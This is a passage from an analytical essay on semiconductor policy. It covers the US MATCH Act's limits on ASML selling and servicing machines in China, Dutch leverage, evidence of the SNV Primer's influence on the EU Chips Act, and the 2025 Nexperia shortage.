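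The rules on new machines also left maintenance largely unrestricted. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Lithography machines need regular spare parts and adjustment, and @lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 advanced ones depend on ASML for this. Kleinhans and Baisakova noted that EUV equipment was hard to maintain, but they did not consider that a government could restrict maintenance as well as sales.

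### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, aims at both. Stanciuc reports that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment directly. Also in April, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote a letter urging the US government to act because ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026).

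Lawmakers have changed the servicing clause several times. A March draft, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would have required officials to seek allied rules refusing all licences for exports to the listed fabs and for servicing there. Under the milder text that the US House of Representatives (2026) prepared for committee in April, allies would normally refuse exports but would only have to require a licence for servicing. According to @lithos_graphein, the Senate version banned the sale of all immersion machines to China and cut off their servicing. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators have since softened the clause again, and that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

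The bill is close to passing. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that it would probably become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the bill's backers needed to attach it to the defence bill. Congress had not voted on the package by 5 December.

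Estimates of the damage to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese article *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reports that JPMorgan expects ASML's 2028 revenue to be 10% lower if the controls take effect. That is about half of China's present share of sales, so the bank apparently does not expect ASML to lose the whole Chinese market. In late November, before the reports of a softer servicing clause, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all and said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026) covers the debate in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying that allies should agree on export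 controls through discussion.

A sudden cut-off would also hurt companies outside China and the Netherlands. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML equipment. If they produced less during the current memory shortage, American cloud companies and consumer electronics makers could pay more for memory.

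### China's own lithography machines

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, and the Chinese government was funding such work long before the bill. Kleinhans and Baisakova had already listed SMEE, a Shanghai lithography company, among the Chinese firms trying to enter the equipment market "with limited success". Dassen's argument still has some merit, because a new toolmaker needs customers who will tolerate its early faults, and a Chinese fab that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its production on a domestic one.

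Immersion machines are China's nearer goal. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. EUV machines are much harder to build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

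The remaining problems are mostly in the optics and in reliability. Zeiss needed decades of experience to make mirrors smooth enough for EUV, and a commercial machine has to print well over a hundred wafers an hour, day after day. Even so, a working light source was a large step for a country without access to ASML's EUV machines, and the Chinese team does not have to match ASML on cost to be useful to Huawei.

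In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs specialists to install it, so it would be much harder to smuggle than chips. In an article from the same month, Liu writes that the rumour was ridiculed.

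### How much leverage ASML gives the Netherlands

Kleinhans and Baisakova's account of ASML's suppliers and customers is a reason to doubt that the company gives the Dutch government much power, though they do not raise the question themselves. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Germann and colleagues put its share at over 25% of ASML's costs. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. ASML builds much of the light source in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. The German and US governments could therefore also stop the production of EUV machines. The small number of customers limits the Dutch government too. Few governments would believe a Dutch threat to withhold machines from Taiwan and South Korea, because ASML would lose much of the revenue that pays for its research and Europe would soon run short of advanced chips.

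China is the large customer that the Netherlands can most plausibly cut off, and the Dutch government has acted against it largely at American urging. Germann and colleagues write that the Dutch state and ASML agreed to follow US sanctions "in law and in spirit". In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that it was lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

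One argument against this view is that ASML's partners depend on it more than it depends on any one of them. A fab that lost access to ASML would have no other source of EUV machines, while ASML could probably sell a cancelled machine to another fab. Zeiss has no other buyer for its EUV optics, and ASML owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona site all use ASML's machines, so the US government could not punish the company severely without hurting US chip production.

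Companies that depend on American technology do not always obey the US either. Germann and colleagues studied Siemens, Merck and SÜSS MicroTec, three German companies in the chip industry. All three relied heavily on American sites, suppliers and technology, yet they delayed compliance with US controls or rearranged their operations to limit their legal exposure.

The Dutch government has shown that it can deny China a technology. It has had this power since 2019, when the US government had to ask for its help. It has not shown that it can keep allowing sales to China when the US government objects, and its ability to do so has shrunk since the US rule of October 2023. No public evidence shows that the Netherlands has traded a licensing decision for a concession from either the United States or China, so its bargaining power is largely untested.

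A joint position with Germany would be stronger, because the two governments together control the finished machines and their most important European parts. But Germany has different interests to protect. Germann and colleagues found that German chip companies are closely tied to the country's carmakers, which sell heavily in China and would be an easy target for retaliation.

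## The Primer and European chip policy

When the Primer came out in October 2020, the EU had no law on chips. The European Commission proposed one in February 2022, and the Chips Act came into force in September 2023. Evidence of the Primer's influence on the Act comes from who cited the Primer, whether officials repeated its wording, and whether governments followed SNV's advice. The Primer ends with questions instead of recommendations, so most of that advice comes from SNV's later papers.

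### Citations and testimony

Other researchers used the Primer as a reference on how the industry works. Niclas Poitiers and Pauline Weil, for example, cite it in *Fishing for Chips* (2022), their assessment of the Chips Act proposal for the French institute Ifri. Such citations show that specialists found the Primer useful, but they are weak evidence that lawmakers did.

In 2022 Kleinhans also appeared before the Dutch parliament and testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. By then SNV had published several more papers on chips, so the invitations don't show what the Primer achieved by itself. The five government bodies that supported the project presumably read the Primer, but there is no public record of what they did with it.

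### The Commission's staff document

The best evidence of the Primer's influence is in the European Commission's *A Chips Act for Europe* (2022), a staff document from May of that year. The Commission normally assesses the impact of a major law before proposing it, but it skipped that step because of the urgency, and its staff wrote this explanation of the proposal instead. Agence Europe's *European Commission clarifies logic behind its proposal on semiconductors* (2022) reports that member states were eagerly awaiting the document so they could proceed with their negotiations.

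Some of its sentences are very close to the Primer's:

| Subject | Kleinhans and Baisakova, October 2020 | Commission staff, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between regions | The chain "relies on collaboration and trade between" six named countries and regions | Production "relies on collaboration and trade between the major semiconductor-producing regions" |
| Resilience | "highly innovative and efficient but not resilient" | "a highly innovative and efficient value chain", but "not resilient" |
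| US export controls | "curb the technological advancements of various Chinese companies by cutting them off" | "curb the technological advance of certain Chinese companies by cutting them off" |

The first two statements also follow each other directly in both texts.

The passages on chemicals are stronger evidence of a link between the two texts. Both name patterning, deposition, etching and polishing in that order, then the Japanese suppliers Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo and Mitsui, then BASF, Linde and Merck. The Commission's list of key suppliers also includes Taiwan Specialty Chemicals Corporation. Kleinhans and Baisakova mention this company only because TSMC had asked it to set up facilities in the United States, and someone independently listing the world's key suppliers would be unlikely to include it. Both texts also list the leading wafer makers in the same order, but this is weak evidence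 because the order follows market share.

It is still an inference that Commission staff borrowed from the Primer. Their chapter on the value chain does not cite it. The chapter's one SNV citation is to *Understanding the Global Chip Shortage*, a 2021 paper by Kleinhans and Julia Hess. Chapters 3 to 8, on markets, technology and the contents of the Act, do not cite SNV. The staff may have found the sentences in a later SNV paper that reused them, or both texts may have drawn on a common source. For the sentence on US controls, the Primer cites an article by the consultancy Eurasia Group, which Commission staff may also have read.

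The staff document came out three months after the proposal, so the similarities can show how the Commission explained the law but cannot establish why it chose those measures.

Commission staff defined choke points more broadly than the Primer. They wrote that a choke point can arise when an essential technology is concentrated in one company or one region, whereas Kleinhans and Baisakova had counted only suppliers. The broader definition also covers EDA software. Citing the US Semiconductor Industry Association, the staff also wrote that more than 50 potential single points of failure represent over 65% of the global market value. They seem to have misread the figure. The industry had counted points where a single region held more than 65% of the world market, which is a much smaller claim.

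The European Commission also wrote in the staff document, incorrectly, that the United States had blocked ASML from shipping an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered. The power to block the shipment belonged to the Netherlands, an EU member state.

### The argument over a 2nm fab

In March 2021 the Commission set a 2030 target for Europe to make 20% of the world's chips by value, and it wanted production to reach the 2nm node. Kleinhans objected a month later in *The Lack of Semiconductor Manufacturing in Europe*, whose subtitle calls the 2nm fab a bad investment. His main reason was a lack of customers. A leading-edge fab has to run near full capacity, and its customers design processors for phones, computers and data centres. Europe has few such companies. Its carmakers and machine builders mostly buy chips made with older processes, so a European 2nm fab would have to win American customers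 from TSMC and Samsung.

The European Commission argued for leading-edge fabs in the staff document. It expected the chip market to double to more than $1 trillion by 2030, with the growth concentrated below 10nm. Self-driving cars and automated factories would need these chips too, and the EU had no foundry for anything smaller than 22nm. Without new investment, Europe's market share could drop below 5%. The Commission also argued that a foundry attracts other companies, as in Taiwan, where large chip designers and packaging companies grew up around TSMC.

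Taiwan is a good example for the Commission's case because TSMC also began without a large home market, and many of its early customers were American. But contract chipmaking was a new business when TSMC started in 1987, and a European foundry would now have to compete with TSMC.

The European Commission's own figures also support Kleinhans. It reported that Europe's share of fabless chip design had fallen from 4% in 2010 to less than 1%, with no EU company in the top 50. Carmakers and industrial manufacturers accounted for 62% of European demand. The shortage that made the law urgent affected microcontrollers (the small processors that control machines) at 40–250nm and analog chips at 40–800nm, none of which a 2nm fab would have made.

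The EU had also missed the Commission's 2013 target of doubling the value of EU chip production by 2020, and Europe's share had fallen. Commission staff gave several reasons, including that the EU had paid too little attention to chip design.

In December 2021 Kleinhans and John Lee of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, recommended that Europe strengthen chip design and advanced packaging. The Chips Act does some of this by funding a shared online platform where small companies can use EDA software and ready-made circuit blocks, and pilot lines where they can test new designs and packaging methods. These measures match SNV's advice but may not have resulted from it, since Commission staff had their own reasons for supporting design and Europe's large research institutes already ran at least 16 pilot lines.

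The EU still sought new fabs. EU law restricts state aid to companies, but the Commission announced that it could approve subsidies for a facility that was the first of its kind in the EU. A fab can qualify through a smaller node, a new material, a new process or lower energy use, so it does not have to be leading-edge.

### The 20% target and the new fabs

Reaching 20% would mean quadrupling European production, according to *Chips Act*, an analysis by the Freiburg think tank cep. Europe had roughly 10% of the market and would have to double its share while the market itself was expected to double in size. Progress is also hard to measure. The target is a share of value, but the European Commission noted that estimates of regional production usually count wafers, because the value of a wafer varies so much.

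The European Court of Auditors concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach the target. It cited the Commission's own July 2024 forecast that the EU's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. The auditors also noted that the Commission controls just 5% of the €86 billion they expected the Act to bring in by 2030. Most of the money has to come from member states and companies, and the Commission cannot make them invest.

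Intel's project in Magdeburg shows how much depended on individual companies. In March 2022 Intel announced two leading-edge fabs there, and the German government later promised almost €10 billion towards a planned investment of €30 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested too much, too soon, without adequate demand.

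This sounds like Kleinhans's argument, but the case is not a clean test of it. Intel was losing money and market share, and it cut back or delayed projects outside Europe too. A healthier company might have kept the German fabs and filled them with its own processors.

A fab in Dresden is better evidence for his view. TSMC is building it with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which each own 10%, and the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid in August 2024. The fab will make chips at 28nm to 12nm, mainly for cars and industry. The European partners are also likely customers, so the project started with a source of demand that a 2nm fab would have lacked. It will strengthen Europe's supply, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, owns the technology and most of the shares.

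### Monitoring and mapping

SNV also disagreed with the Commission about how to prevent shortages. Under the 2022 proposal, national authorities would watch for early signs of a shortage, such as longer delivery times or rising prices. If a shortage became serious, the Commission could activate a crisis stage, which would allow it to demand information from companies, buy chips jointly for member states, and order certain fabs to serve critical sectors such as health and energy first.

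In June 2022 SNV opposed government monitoring of supply chains. There is good reason to doubt such monitoring, because companies often don't know who supplies their suppliers, and in a shortage they order more than they need, which makes demand look higher than it is. The European Commission acknowledged the problem of inflated orders and hoped to determine real demand through a shared, anonymous platform.

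A month later, SNV explained how governments should map the value chain instead of monitoring it. Mapping shows which companies and countries each step relies on, so a government can find weaknesses long before anything goes wrong, whereas monitoring is meant to show when a shortage is coming. Kleinhans and Baisakova had mapped the chain on a small scale in the Primer.

The final Chips Act retained monitoring but also requires the Commission to carry out a "strategic mapping" of the EU's chip sector. The proposal had only a narrower risk assessment. This is the closest match between SNV's advice and a change in the law, and the paper came out during the negotiations. SNV may have contributed to the change, but Commission staff had already called for a deeper understanding of the supply chain, pointing to a survey by the US Department of Commerce.

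After the Act passed, Kleinhans still argued in his July 2024 paper, *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, that the EU was pursuing chip policy without a clear strategy. The Primer had a similar gap because it did not rank its three aims for governments.

### The Nexperia shortage

In October 2025 European carmakers ran short of some of the simplest chips used in cars. The chips came from Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September the Dutch government had taken the power to block decisions by Nexperia's management, because it feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. A few days later the Chinese government banned exports from Nexperia's plant in China. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its products to China for packaging.

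Many of these products are discrete semiconductors, such as single transistors and diodes, and cost a few cents. Kleinhans and Baisakova concentrated on integrated circuits, which made up 80% of semiconductor sales in 2019, and mentioned discretes mainly as a European strength. Sales figures are a poor guide to this kind of risk, because a carmaker cannot finish a car that is missing a part worth a few cents.

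Nexperia was not a choke point by the Primer's definition, because several other companies make similar parts. But a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement, which can take months.

The Chips Act was of little use in the Nexperia shortage. The Commission did not activate the crisis stage, and an order to serve critical sectors first would not have bound the packaging plant in China. Monitoring delivery times would have given little warning, because the shortage began with two government decisions made within a week of each other. A map of Nexperia's production would have shown the Dutch government in advance how China could retaliate. The episode supports SNV's preference for mapping over monitoring.

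The immediate danger passed in November, when China began to allow exports for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order. SNV and MERICS had rightly drawn attention to packaging, but the advanced packaging they recommended would not have replaced Nexperia's plant. Packaging a transistor is cheap, routine work, and European companies had moved much of it to Asia to save money.

### Chips Act 2.0 and indispensability

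The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, would repeal and replace the 2023 Act. This time the Commission prepared an *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the proposal can become law. The first Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the second would take effect in early 2028.

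During the debate that led to the new proposal, European governments increasingly spoke of "indispensability". The idea is that Europe should hold positions in the value chain that other countries cannot do without, so that they have a reason not to cut Europe off. In September 2025, all 27 member states signed a declaration by the Dutch-led Semicon Coalition that included indispensability among its aims.

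This is close to Kleinhans and Baisakova's question of how industrial policy could build leverage. The Dutch economics ministry had also supported SNV's project, so the idea could have passed from the Primer to the coalition. But several governments had similar ideas in 2020. In April, six months before the Primer, Xi Jinping told Chinese officials to make international production chains more dependent on China to deter foreign supply cut-offs. In December, Japan's ruling party called for "strategic indispensability", which is much closer to today's European term.

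The 2022 staff document is also evidence against the idea that indispensability entered European policy directly from the Primer. In describing the Act's measures, the European Commission mentions "negotiating leverage" only for the joint purchase of chips by member states. Commission staff apparently used the Primer's description of the industry but did not take up its question about power over other countries. Indispensability more likely came from Japan's example and from years of American and Chinese export controls.
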